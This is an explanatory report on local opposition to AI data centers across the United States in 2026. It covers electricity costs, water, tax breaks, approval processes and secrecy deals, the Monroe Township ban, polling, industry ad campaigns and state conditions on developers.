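# Local opposition to AI data centers in the United States in 2026: electricity bills, water and tax breaks

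## What a data center needs from a town, and who approves it

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Online banking, shopping and cloud storage have depended on them for years. In 2026, as technology companies planned much larger ones for artificial intelligence (AI), residents of towns and counties across the United States organized to stop them. Their main complaints were that data centers raise electricity bills, use too much water and receive tax breaks while giving little back. Developers and the officials who supported them pointed to tax revenue, construction work and permanent jobs.

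By June the dispute was national news. Salon's *AI data centers are taking over. These Americans are fighting back* described a campaign in Monroe Township, New Jersey, where an organizer counted more than 100 people at every council meeting on a proposed building of one million square feet. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, a Grist story by Teirstein and Yoder that Spotlight PA republished, cited a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. It also reported more than 800 opposition groups in 49 states. In *Harvard scholar*, a Fortune essay, the Harvard researcher Rachel Mural (2026) described towns pausing permits while they wrote rules, and a utility authority near Detroit that halted water and sewer service to data centers for a year. In *The Small-Town Revolt Against Big Tech*, published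 in The Nation, Etelson (2026) wrote that two-thirds of future sites are slated for rural areas and that at least 48 local moratoria (temporary legal pauses on applications) were in place, though she added that some rural residents welcome the revenue and jobs. Much of this coverage leaned toward the opponents, so it is better evidence of how far the anger had spread than of who is right about bills or water.

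### How large the sites are

Most of the fights concern hyperscale data centers, very large computing sites that a big technology company builds for itself or rents from a developer. They usually draw from tens of megawatts to more than a gigawatt. The Pennsylvania Department of Community & Economic Development's *Data Center Toolkit* (2026), a guide for municipal officials, distinguishes them from enterprise data centers, which serve a single organization, and colocation centers, where many businesses share a building. According to Salon, a typical hyperscale site needs about 10 acres, but many proposals are more than twice that size. The campus for OpenAI and Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan, covers 250 acres and will draw 1.4 gigawatts.

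AI has made data centers larger because of the chips it runs on. These chips, called accelerators, do many calculations at once, and operators pack them tightly. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) give the example of a single rack with 72 accelerators in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Training a model, which means having it learn from large amounts of data, also uses the chips heavily. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues assume that servers run at 80% of their computing capacity during training and at 20% when they answer users' requests. Developers of training sites therefore look for a lot of power and land in one place, and they have moved into states that had few data centers before.

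AI is still the smaller part of the load. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) put it at 15 to 25% of the electricity that data centers use, and rising quickly. (EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, is a research body that utilities largely fund.)

### Megawatts, homes and the national share

A kilowatt is 1,000 watts, a megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. These units measure how fast something uses electricity. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household bill, is the amount of electricity a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour.

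The average American home bought 10,791 kWh of electricity in 2022, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *How much electricity does an American home use?* That averages about 1.2 kilowatts over the 8,760 hours in a year, so one megawatt running around the clock matches the use of roughly 800 homes. At that rate, a new data center of 100 to 1,000 MW uses the same amount of electricity as 80,000 to 800,000 homes, the range EPRI gives.

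Comparing a data center's power demand to that of homes can mislead. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) equated a 300 MW project in Louisiana with 200,000 homes "on a summer day", when homes use more power than usual. Based on average use over the year, the figure would be about 240,000. Announced megawatts also exceed actual use. New sites take several years to fill with equipment, and Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use around half of their grid connection capacity on average.

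Data centers used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, and their consumption had more than doubled in five years, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) projects that they will use 9 to 17% by 2030. The range is wide because nobody knows how many announced projects companies will finish. The low case includes most of the sites under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high case includes all the sites in both groups, plus 30% of those in early planning.

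Smith and colleagues instead started from expected shipments of servers and chips, and estimated a share of 4.7% for 2024 and 11.8% for 2030, with outer bounds of 9.5% and 15.3%. The two sets of figures differ slightly in scope, since EPRI includes cryptocurrency mining and the Berkeley team leaves it out. Their agreement suggests that the share will probably at least double by 2030. But the estimates are not fully independent, because project announcements and chip orders both reflect the same investment plans, and a slump in AI spending would lower both.

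A figure of about 2% also circulates. It comes from a Harvard-led study, reported in Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026), that covers only the 403 hyperscale sites the researchers could verify.

Data centers' share of electricity use in a state can differ greatly from their national share. In Oregon, their share rose from about 3% in 2015 to about 23% in 2025. Dominion Energy, the largest seller of electricity in Virginia, estimated that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025.

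### What a household bill pays for

American households paid an average of 17.30 cents per kWh in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices*. At average use, that is about $155 a month. The money covers four main costs, and a new large customer can affect each of them.

- Energy is the electricity itself. When demand rises, grid operators turn to more expensive power plants, which raises the wholesale price (what suppliers pay for power in the market).
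- Capacity is what power plants receive for being available in a future year, apart from the electricity they sell. A large customer increases the amount of capacity that a region must have, and the price climbs if new plants are slow to arrive.
- Transmission is the network of high-voltage lines. A large site may need new lines, and utilities recover the cost from customers.
- Distribution is the local network of wires and substations. Here the effect depends on whether the utility charges the newcomer for upgrades or spreads the cost over everyone.

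Bills also carry riders, extra charges that a state commission approves for particular costs. The share of the bill that goes to each cost varies by place and year. In WHYY's *Electricity bills are going up in the Philly region*, the energy consultant Abe Silverman estimated that roughly half of the average bill pays for local delivery and the other half for the electricity itself. PJM operates the grid and power market covering all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and Washington, D.C. Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, said at Brookings (2026) that energy makes up about half of the wholesale cost in PJM, but that its share can vary from 40 to 80%.

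A large customer can also push bills down. Watten and colleagues point out that much of a power system's cost is fixed, so a customer that buys a lot of electricity without requiring much new construction leaves a smaller share of that cost for everyone else. Whether bills rise or fall depends on how much spare capacity exists and how quickly utilities can add more.

A town council has almost no control over electricity charges. According to the Ohio Legislature's *Electricity Costs Explained* (2026), federal regulators approve the formulas behind wholesale and transmission charges, while the state's utility commission approves distribution charges and riders. The Pennsylvania department concludes that, within one regional grid, a data center will likely have the same effect on power costs whether it is built in this municipality, the next one or a neighboring state. That weakens opponents'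 case for blocking a local project over power costs. The department's job includes attracting investment, but its reasoning is sound for the wholesale part of the bill. It is weaker for local distribution lines, whose costs stay with one utility's customers.

### Who must say yes, and in what order

A data center needs approval from several bodies. The table shows the usual sequence, based on the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), the Pennsylvania guide and recent cases. The process varies by state, and many of these reviews run at the same time.

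| Who decides | What the developer needs | Has the public heard yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | A sale, or an option to buy | No |
| Economic development agency | Help with the site, and often a tax incentive | Usually not |
| Electric utility | A study of the available power, then a connection agreement | Usually not at the study stage |
| City council or county board, in early votes | Annexation, a special tax district or new zoning definitions | Often not: the vote is public, but the agenda may not mention a data center |
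| Planning commission, then the council or zoning board | Rezoning or a special permit, if existing rules do not already allow the project | Yes, usually at a hearing |
| State utility commission | Approval of some large power contracts | Yes, through a public docket |
| Water and sewer utility | A commitment to serve the site | Varies |
| State air regulator | A permit for backup generators or an on-site power plant | Yes, with a comment period |
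| Building and fire officials | Construction permits and inspections | Yes, but generally with no chance to comment |

Residents have the most influence over the zoning decision, but not every project needs one. Zoning rules divide land into districts and list the uses each district allows. If data centers are a by-right use, the developer only has to meet the general standards for similar buildings. If they are a conditional use, the council must approve each project and may attach conditions, for instance on noise or water sources. If the rules do not allow them, the developer has to ask for rezoning.

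The Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) allows 12 to 24 months for rezoning, six to nine for a site plan, and one or two for a building permit. A developer that finds land where data centers are allowed by right can skip rezoning, including the hearing where opponents would have had the best chance of blocking the project. In Utah, a project that already complies with local rules generally goes through an administrative review, for which state law requires no hearing.

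Localities choose between these routes. In Virginia, Fairfax County permits data centers by right in selected commercial and industrial zones, while Harrisonburg removed that permission and now requires a special use permit (National League of Cities, 2025). The definitions in a zoning ordinance can matter as much as the zoning map. Wisconsin Watch reported in *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* that the council in Menomonie, Wisconsin, amended its ordinance in 2024 so that "warehousing" included data centers, more than a year before the city announced a $1.6 billion data center proposal. The council reversed the change in January 2026, after residents objected.

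The public has less opportunity to weigh in on the utility and state approvals. Utah's utility commission reviews certain large power contracts in a public docket, but the law does not require a notice or comment period for each project. A data center that gets its cooling water from an existing provider usually needs no direct review by the state's water-rights division, while one that seeks its own water right faces public notice and a 20-day protest period. The air permit process allows more public input. Utah requires a permit once a site emits five tons a year of any of the main regulated pollutants, and the public has at least 30 days to comment on the draft.

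### What happens before the announcement

Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000, shows how much a locality can settle before a data center is publicly announced. On December 1, 2023, its development corporation signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) with a shell company called Balloonist LLC. The agreement barred the corporation from revealing even that a project existed. In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 for a predevelopment agreement with another shell company, and in November it created a tax district to help fund the development. Neither meeting's agenda mentioned a data center. The public announcement came in February 2025, 14 months after the NDA, and Meta confirmed in December 2025 that the $1 billion project was its own. The head of the development corporation told Wisconsin Watch that for months nobody knew whether the project would go ahead, and that the city had been as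 transparent as it could.

Oklahoma has similar cases. The Frontier, a news outlet there, found that the Claremore council approved an equipment agreement with a developer's shell company and signed a utility agreement in May 2025, seven months before the plans became public. A city official also offered to arrange a private meeting with just one county commissioner to avoid a quorum, which would have required a meeting notice. The Sand Springs council annexed 827 acres eight months before it approved a Google data center there. The city manager said the city knew of no definite plans at the time, only that a third-party developer hoped to attract a data center.

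NDAs are common in this business. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found that 25 of the 31 local governments he surveyed in Virginia had signed them (Sun-Gazette, 2026), though other accounts say it was 25 of 31 projects. Companies want NDAs partly to keep competitors from learning where they are building. Wes Cummins, chief executive of the developer Applied Digital, said in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public that a new campus can also count as inside information under securities law. He argued that an NDA protects local officials from breaking insider-trading rules by accident, but conceded that the practice "just feels sneaky to people."

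These reasons justify keeping some facts private for a time, but they don't show that a town has to hide the whole project. West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, signed no NDAs for a $10 billion data center and posted the land, water, power and tax documents on its website. Residents still worry about water, noise and the tax incentives, but they can read the terms. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned NDAs on data center projects at the agencies he oversees, but municipalities can still sign them.

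## The case against: what residents and organizers object to

Opponents see data centers as a bad trade in which their towns share power lines and water with some of the richest companies in the world and get few permanent jobs in return. The Jersey Vindicator quoted a resident of East Greenwich, New Jersey: "Our neighborhoods should not be sacrificed for Big Tech profits." According to Teirstein and Yoder, four technology companies were on course to spend $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Hayes (2026) reported in *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* that New Jersey households were paying nearly $400 a year more for electricity than the year before. The increase made people less willing to host a data center, regardless of how much of it data centers caused.

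Opponents object that data centers create few jobs for their size. A finished data center needs 25 to 100 workers, while a large warehouse employs hundreds, according to *Data Center in Monroe Twp. Shuttered Before Development Starts* (Zaffarese, 2026).

People who live close by also worry about noise and exhaust. Cooling equipment runs day and night. In Vineland, New Jersey, a resident's video of a constant whine from a partly built data center spread widely online, and Zaffarese reported that the sound was audible half a mile away. The video can't establish how loud the site is or will be, but it gave neighboring towns a specific example to fear. The exhaust comes from generators, which some data centers install to guarantee an uninterrupted power supply. Jeremiah Johnson, an environmental researcher at North Carolina State University, told Salon that the community next door bears the pollution.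 Exposure depends heavily on how operators use the generators. A backup generator runs during tests and outages, while an on-site power plant may run all year.

Many residents are also angry about how late they found out about the projects. In Coweta County, Georgia, a woman who had moved there for the quiet learned from a news article in early 2025 that a developer wanted to build a data center of more than 4.9 million square feet behind her home. She started a Facebook group that has grown to more than 8,000 members, according to Shah (2026) in *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S.* The county board still approved the project by a vote of 3–2, and the members in favor cited its long-term financial benefits.

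### The Monroe Township campaign

Residents of Monroe Township, in southern New Jersey, found out late that data centers could be built there, but they still won. The developer Hexa Builders acquired about 170 acres of farmland in the township in 2022, and the township approved a plan for warehouses. In the first half of 2025, the township amended the plan to allow data centers as well, and few residents noticed.

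Councilman John Valentine did not object at the time. He told Zaffarese that he didn't know what a data center was, and that someone had described it as the gentler option, with perhaps 20 employees instead of 700 or 800 trucks around the clock. Then he heard from Jonathan Duff, a law student and volunteer with the Pinelands Alliance, a conservation group. Duff had learned of the plan in January 2026 and written to every council member. Only Valentine replied, and the two drafted an ordinance to stop the project.

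Residents' objections made a planning board meeting that January last more than four hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026). The board still approved a preliminary plan for the site that covered only warehouses and distribution, but many people suspected "a data center in disguise", as Pinelands Alliance's *Data Center Victories* (2026) put it. Hexa later said in court papers that it had already expressed interest in building a data center.

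More than 100 people came to the council meeting on March 11, which ran past midnight. Many had heard about the project only days earlier on social media. The attendees' main fear was for the Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer, which lies under the site and supplies more than a million people. At that point every council member except Valentine still wanted to keep data centers as a permitted use. Mayor Gregory Wolfe and other members then met with four environmental groups, and on March 16 Wolfe announced that the township would take data centers out of the plan.

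Valentine objected that a later council could put them back. On April 22 the council passed one ordinance repealing the 2025 change and another banning data centers throughout the township. By then Hexa had prepared an application to turn one of its warehouses into a one-million-square-foot data center.

The other council meetings drew similar crowds. Wolfe wrote in South Jersey Media's *Data centers on the mayoral agenda* that residents of municipalities surrounding Monroe also spoke against the project. Kayleigh Henry, a 20-year-old organizer with the Climate Revolution Action Network, advises people to attend meetings in towns other than their own.

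In Monroe Township's *Ordinance O:25-2026* (2026), the council justified the ban by citing the scale of the buildings, possible noise, backup power systems and a poor fit with nearby farms and homes. It did not mention the aquifer or household bills, the objections residents pressed hardest. Nobody had tested the claim that the project would drain the aquifer. Testing it would have been hard because water demand would depend on the tenant's cooling system, and Hexa had no tenant. Land use is also the safer legal basis for a zoning ordinance. Hexa sued for $300 million in June, and the case was still before a federal court in November, when Tech Justice Law (2026) filed a brief supporting the township.

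Henry's organization then provided guidance on two more New Jersey measures. Millville banned large data centers in May, after promotions for a 66-acre "Energy & Data Center Campus" circulated online. Andover officials had planned to rezone an industrial property for a data center, but after videos of residents berating them went viral, the township banned data centers instead. Its mayor, Tom Walsh, told Hayes that he had been "naive" about the reaction and that "all the money in the world isn't worth the divisiveness." A developer sued Andover in July.

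Another New Jersey town, Pemberton, had passed a ban in February, before Monroe acted. Bans spread quickly after the spring. Hayes counted more than 25 municipal bans by August 5, and later that month Insider NJ's *Jackson Becomes 38th New Jersey Town to Ban Data Centers* put the total at 38.

### Three different demands

Opponents at these meetings make three demands, and a town can meet one without meeting the others. News coverage often treats everyone there as wanting the same thing.

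- Keep the project out. Monroe's ban does this, and it applies to every future data center as well as Hexa's. The only exception is for small server rooms inside buildings such as hospitals and schools.
- Pause, and study it first. The Pinelands Alliance has collected almost 9,200 signatures for a three-year statewide moratorium on large data centers, according to SJ Climate News. A pause leaves open what happens at the end of it.
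- Improve the terms. In March, Monroe drafted rules that would have limited noise and required closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same liquid past the servers, so that a data center would not draw on groundwater. The council shelved the draft and chose the ban.

The same people can hold more than one of these positions. The Pinelands Alliance, for example, celebrates local bans while petitioning for a statewide pause. Developers may also prefer one demand to another. Jim Maley, Hexa's lawyer, is a commissioner in nearby Collingswood, where he argued for a six-month wait to write standards and called the proposed ban "a ban of reaction." He abstained, and the other two commissioners passed the ban, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Monroe Township has requested the dismissal of a $300 million lawsuit* (2026).

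Nationally, rules about who pays appear to have the widest appeal. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), based on an August survey of 2,007 adults, ranks these cost protections as the most popular policies, though a pause is also popular. The survey's co-sponsor, the technology think tank ITIF, wants more data centers built. Still, the result suggests that some people who tell pollsters they oppose data centers would accept one on better terms.

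### What people tell pollsters

The most widely quoted poll is Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Later figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, and a Heatmap Pro poll described in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

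| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What it measured | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | Favor or oppose building data centers for AI in the local area | 71% (48% strongly) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | Support, oppose or neither: new data centers in the area | 61% (44% strongly) |
| Heatmap Pro, in NationofChange | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | Support or oppose a data center nearby | About 75% |
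| Rasmussen Reports | Published November 23 | Voters | Would oppose local construction | 57% |

Wording makes a large difference to poll results. Annenberg also ran its question in February and March, around the time of Gallup's poll, and found only 49% opposed. Gallup asked specifically about AI, and nearly everyone took a side. Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which a quarter of people chose in the summer. Following one pollster over time is therefore safer than comparing two. Annenberg's figure rose 12 points in about four months, and Heatmap Pro's rose from about 70% in May to about 75% in August. Rasmussen's lower number in November doesn't show that opposition had fallen, because the question and the sample were different.

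In April, Gallup asked 2,054 members of its panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or a better use for the land. A similar share mentioned costs, including higher utility bills, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Among supporters, 55% cited jobs.

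Pew Research Center asked 10,548 adults in July and August to judge a list of data centers' effects. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reported that 54% thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. Half thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38%, and 49% thought they were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby, up from 30%. Only 24% thought they were mostly bad for local jobs.

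In an earlier survey, people's expectations about quality of life predicted their support for data centers nearly three times as strongly as their views on power prices, pollution, jobs or growth, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist, designed the YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans in November 2025, when opinion was still evenly split. But "quality of life" can include noise, traffic and jobs. People who already dislike a project are also likely to say that it would make life worse, so the link does not prove that concerns about quality of life cause opposition.

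Researchers disagree about how much of the opposition is about AI. Ansolabehere concluded that Americans judge data centers much as they judge other big industrial projects. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute concluded the opposite from a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities but used data centers to pass judgment on the AI industry. Between Annenberg's two surveys, however, opposition to local data centers jumped while views of AI's likely effect on the country barely moved. Heavy users of AI were almost as opposed (60%) as people who never used it (64%). A general dislike of AI may help explain who objects, but growing dislike cannot account for the jump in opposition.

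Most of these answers also come from people with no direct experience of a data center. Only 8% of Americans know for sure that there is one near their home, according to Fortune (2026), and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported in June that most people feel they don't know a lot about data centers. The polls measure what people expect and provide little evidence of what neighbors of existing sites have experienced.

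### Secrecy and the Reddit study

Secrecy is a prominent complaint online, though it is not among the main reasons Gallup reported. For *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) collected Reddit posts that mentioned data centers and kept 798 after filtering, with 102,328 comments. Two people labeled a sample of 300 posts as for, against or neutral, and DeepSeek v3.1, an open AI model, then labeled the whole set. The model agreed with the human labels somewhat less often than the two people agreed with each other.

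The model classed 31% of the posts as against data centers, 12% as in favor and 57% as taking no side. Posts against drew 43,946 comments, about 8.5 times as many as posts in favor. The researchers sorted 243 opposing posts into four clusters of argument:

- the use of scarce resources, 42.8%
- contested approvals and secrecy, 34.2%
- political calls to stop or pause construction, 12.8%
- who benefits and who pays, 8.2%

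The remaining 2% fitted none of them.

These shares describe posts, and the researchers did not label individual comments. The secrecy cluster also includes posts about strain on the grid, so its share does not mean that a third of opponents complain of secrecy. The labeling rules probably enlarged the opposing group, because they counted any post expressing concern about water or electricity as against, as well as news of a rejected project. Reddit users are not a representative sample of people in affected towns, some of the posts concern Canada, and the data end in January 2026, before most of the events in Monroe. The study is better evidence that secrecy is a common theme than of how common it is. Its absence from Gallup's main reasons is not surprising, since people can resent a hidden deal only after they learn of it.

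### Why the opposition crosses party lines

Majorities in both parties oppose local data centers, often for different reasons. Data Center Watch, a tracking project quoted by Teirstein and Yoder, found that Republican officials tend to object to tax incentives and strain on the grid, while Democrats stress the environment and resource use. Both sets of objections lead officials to vote against rezoning. In Howell, New Jersey, an all-Republican council worked with climate activists and unanimously passed a ban, according to Insider NJ's *Howell Becomes the Latest New Jersey Municipality to Ban Data Centers*.

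Voters in both parties also face high living costs and distrust technology executives. In one survey that Teirstein and Yoder cite, just 7% of voters trusted those executives to make decisions affecting their lives. In another, 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans. The issue is also new, so neither party had an established position for its voters to follow.

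Opposition to data centers may be becoming more partisan. In Gallup's March poll, 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans. By August, opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 points among Democrats and 43 among Republicans in Heatmap Pro's poll. President Trump has spoken in favor of data centers, and Public First found that Democratic voters increasingly see opposition as their party's position. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against data centers, told Teirstein and Yoder that the current fight reminds him of the early one over fracking, when many Republicans were angry too. Fracking later split voters along party lines, and only five states now ban it.

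## The case for building, and the case for building on conditions

Supporters of data centers argue that a town gains more by hosting one than by refusing it. They include technology companies, developers, many utilities, landowners with sites to sell, construction unions and local officials. Others, among them consumer advocates and several governors, would accept data centers only on binding terms. They say a data center should pay every cost it causes and disclose how much power and water it uses.

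### The argument for building

Supporters' argument about electricity bills is based on the grid's fixed costs. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, argues in *New Study Confirms What We've Been Saying* that steady new demand spreads those costs over more electricity sales and often justifies building newer, more efficient plants.

Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kWh, so each kWh carries 10 cents of fixed cost. A data center that buys another 2 billion kWh lowers this to 8.3 cents if serving it requires no new construction. If it requires new plants and lines costing $300 million a year, the fixed cost per kWh rises to 10.8 cents. Other customers gain only if the data center adds less than 10 cents of fixed cost for each kWh it buys.

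NetChoice believes data centers have met that test so far. It cites a working paper by researchers at EPRI and Watershed, who found that data centers slightly lowered household rates between 2015 and 2024. NetChoice blames recent increases on aging equipment, extreme weather, renewable energy mandates and plant closures. But it concedes shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the effect if supply can't keep up with demand.

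Property tax revenue is another argument for building. A data center holds expensive equipment that a county can tax, and it needs few public services. The National Taxpayers Union, a nonprofit that favors low taxes, points to Loudoun County, Virginia, which got 38% of its revenue from data centers in 2025 and has cut taxes, as The Center Square reported in *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks*. The county board members who approved the Coweta project in Georgia gave a similar reason for their votes. The National Taxpayers Union also warns governments against giving away too much of that revenue in tax breaks.

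The jobs argument is mostly about construction, and the building trades unions make it more bluntly than the companies do. "They do create a hell of a lot of construction jobs," said Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council (Levy, 2026, *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*). A union official in Columbus, Ohio, estimated that data centers supply at least 40% of his members' work hours, and an electricians' local in the Washington, D.C., area put its share at 50% or more. In southwestern Pennsylvania, where power plants had been closing, a boilermakers' local that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200.

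Those figures come from places with a lot of data center work, and they don't show how many jobs go to residents of the host town. The union share of the work is also uncertain. The plumbers and pipefitters' union says its members work on more than 90% of US data center projects, while a contractors' association suggests about a third of the labor is union. Both could be right, since a project can employ some union plumbers and many nonunion workers.

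Permanent jobs are a weaker part of the case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Data Center Core Messages* (2026), a set of talking points for supporters, lists 100 to 150 permanent jobs at a typical hyperscale campus, with an average technician salary of $85,000. Opponents cite a lower figure, 25 to 100 workers for a finished data center, but a campus can contain several buildings.

Supporters say that newer closed-loop cooling systems use little water. The amount depends on how the loop releases heat, since some designs still evaporate water at that stage.

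Supporters also warn that a rejected project will go somewhere else. Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium partly to preserve a project in the town of Jay. *No Free Ride*, a memo from the center-left think tank Third Way, argues that the tax revenue might otherwise have gone elsewhere. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers and pipefitters' union, told Levy that if his union opposed construction, "the data centers would still be getting built."

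A data center affects wholesale electricity prices across its regional grid, so a town that refuses one may still pay part of the cost if another community on the grid accepts it, and would collect none of the tax revenue. But as bans spread, it becomes less certain that another community will accept it.

### Leading in AI

The national argument is that the United States needs data centers to stay ahead in AI. Levy reported that union leaders have adopted the tech companies' language about a national security race with China. In the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *A Model for the Nation*, Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions, called data centers "critical infrastructure" for the digital economy, data security and national security. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, which represents companies from chipmakers to data center operators, combines this argument with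 a message about American jobs. According to Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025), the coalition planned to promote President Trump's AI Action Plan and resist greater scrutiny of the industry.

The Chamber's own research suggests that the national argument does little to win over towns. In its survey, 61% of Republicans found "America staying competitive in AI" convincing, but the message had a net score of only +4 among all respondents. The talking points advise spokespeople to lead with other messages when addressing communities. People who accept the national case may still not see why the data center has to be built near them.

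### Who pays for the campaigns

Technology companies, investors and unions fund several campaigns for data centers. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, includes Microsoft, Google, Meta and the data center operator QTS. Since 2024 it has set up advocacy groups in eight states, including Virginia Connects and Connected Georgia, according to *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026). The groups' ads in five of those states had nearly 54 million YouTube views, by Moore's count.

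One of the groups, Oregon Connects, registered on March 4, the day the Oregon House voted for a one-year pause on a tax break for data centers. Its ads say that data centers are "committed to paying their costs, so Oregon families don't." Baumhardt (2026), in *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states*, found nearly identical ads in other states. North Carolina Connects alone spent almost $370,000 on television ads in a month. Spokespeople for Oregon Connects would not say who funds its ads, and the law does not require such groups to name their donors publicly. Josh Levi, the coalition's president, said the campaign was meant to be transparent about how data centers operate, including their "responsible usage of water."

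Critics dispute the claim about costs. Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Moore that in most cases that have reached regulators, data centers are not paying to build new power plants. Juan Carlos Ordóñez of the Oregon Center for Public Policy, a left-leaning nonprofit, said that companies truly committed to paying their costs would not take hundreds of millions of dollars in property tax breaks.

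Build American AI, a nonprofit, had about $50 million on hand when it announced a data center campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, Curi (2026) reported in *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. Moore traced the group's ties to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The group is also starting a political action committee to back state and federal candidates who share its agenda.

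A third campaign, the American Infrastructure Alliance, was formed by Blackstone, OpenAI, QTS and the investment company SoftBank Group with the electricians, plumbers, ironworkers and other unions, according to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026). It plans to offer officials in seven states help with writing standards, and hopes to prevent moratoriums in return. "Blanket bans on necessary infrastructure projects would set back our economy," said Kenneth Cooper, the electricians' international president.

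The alliance's own poll in Ohio found that 67% of respondents had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18% a favorable one. The balance reversed when the pollsters described data centers that promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. That reversal explains why the ads focus on paying costs, but the poll doesn't measure whether companies keep their promises.

Some companies also spend under their own names. Meta paid more than $6 million for television ads with the message that data centers create jobs, including one set in Altoona, Iowa, according to the New York Times' *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers* (2026). In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a $1 billion fund for communities that host data centers, as Semafor reported in *US tech leaders stage data center charm offensive* (2026).

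The industry also pays for research. The Data Center Coalition commissioned a report from the consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics and promoted it in May. *Data center industry confronts the affordability debate* (Colman, 2026) described the effort as a response to the belief that data centers are the main cause of rising bills.

### Making the newcomer pay

Those who would accept data centers on conditions start from the risk to other customers. Steve DeFrank, chairman of Pennsylvania's utility commission, summed up their principle as "growth should pay for growth" in *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026). Patrick Cicero, a lawyer with the Pennsylvania Utility Law Project, which represents low-income customers, said he wants to prevent the richest companies from getting windfalls while "a grandmother in Pennsylvania gets stuck with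 an electric bill she cannot ..."

PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, has the most specific plan for applying the principle to power plants. Its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) recommends that large data centers bring their own new generation. The plants would have to be in suitable locations and produce power at roughly the hours the data centers need it. In exchange, both the plants and the data centers would get a faster route to a grid connection.

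Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told the trade publication Utility Dive that PJM would hold a separate auction for data centers that can't bring their own supply, and buy capacity under 15-year contracts. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, based on a forecast of demand. If that forecast includes data centers that companies never finish, all customers pay for unneeded plants. A separate auction leaves that risk with the data centers. The monitor also wants the data centers to be the only buyers in those contracts, so that other customers would not owe the money if a data center failed.

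In November, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December capacity auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They warned that going ahead could unnecessarily cost consumers billions of dollars.

### Terms set by governors and towns

Governors in both parties, including some who had promoted data centers, have moved toward placing conditions on them. Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment in 2025. He has said of the companies, "They can afford to be good neighbors." In August 2026 he signed *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026), which covers new permit applications for data centers with a peak demand above 25 MW.

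The order calls for developers to sign a legally binding agreement with the state's environmental department. In it, they must promise to pay for the new generation and power lines their project needs, consult residents early, hire and train local workers, and conserve water. They must also negotiate community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer commits money or services to local priorities. Applicants for the state's sales tax exemption must meet the same terms. Every operating data center must report its monthly energy and water use each year, starting in July 2027, and name its water sources.

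A developer can refuse to sign and still seek a permit, but the department will not start its review until the project has all its local approvals. Developers who sign get an earlier review but still need local approval before they can get a permit. The order has less direct force over power costs because the utility commission decides what utilities charge. The order therefore directs the governor's special counsel for energy affordability to press the commission for rules that would keep data center costs off other customers' bills.

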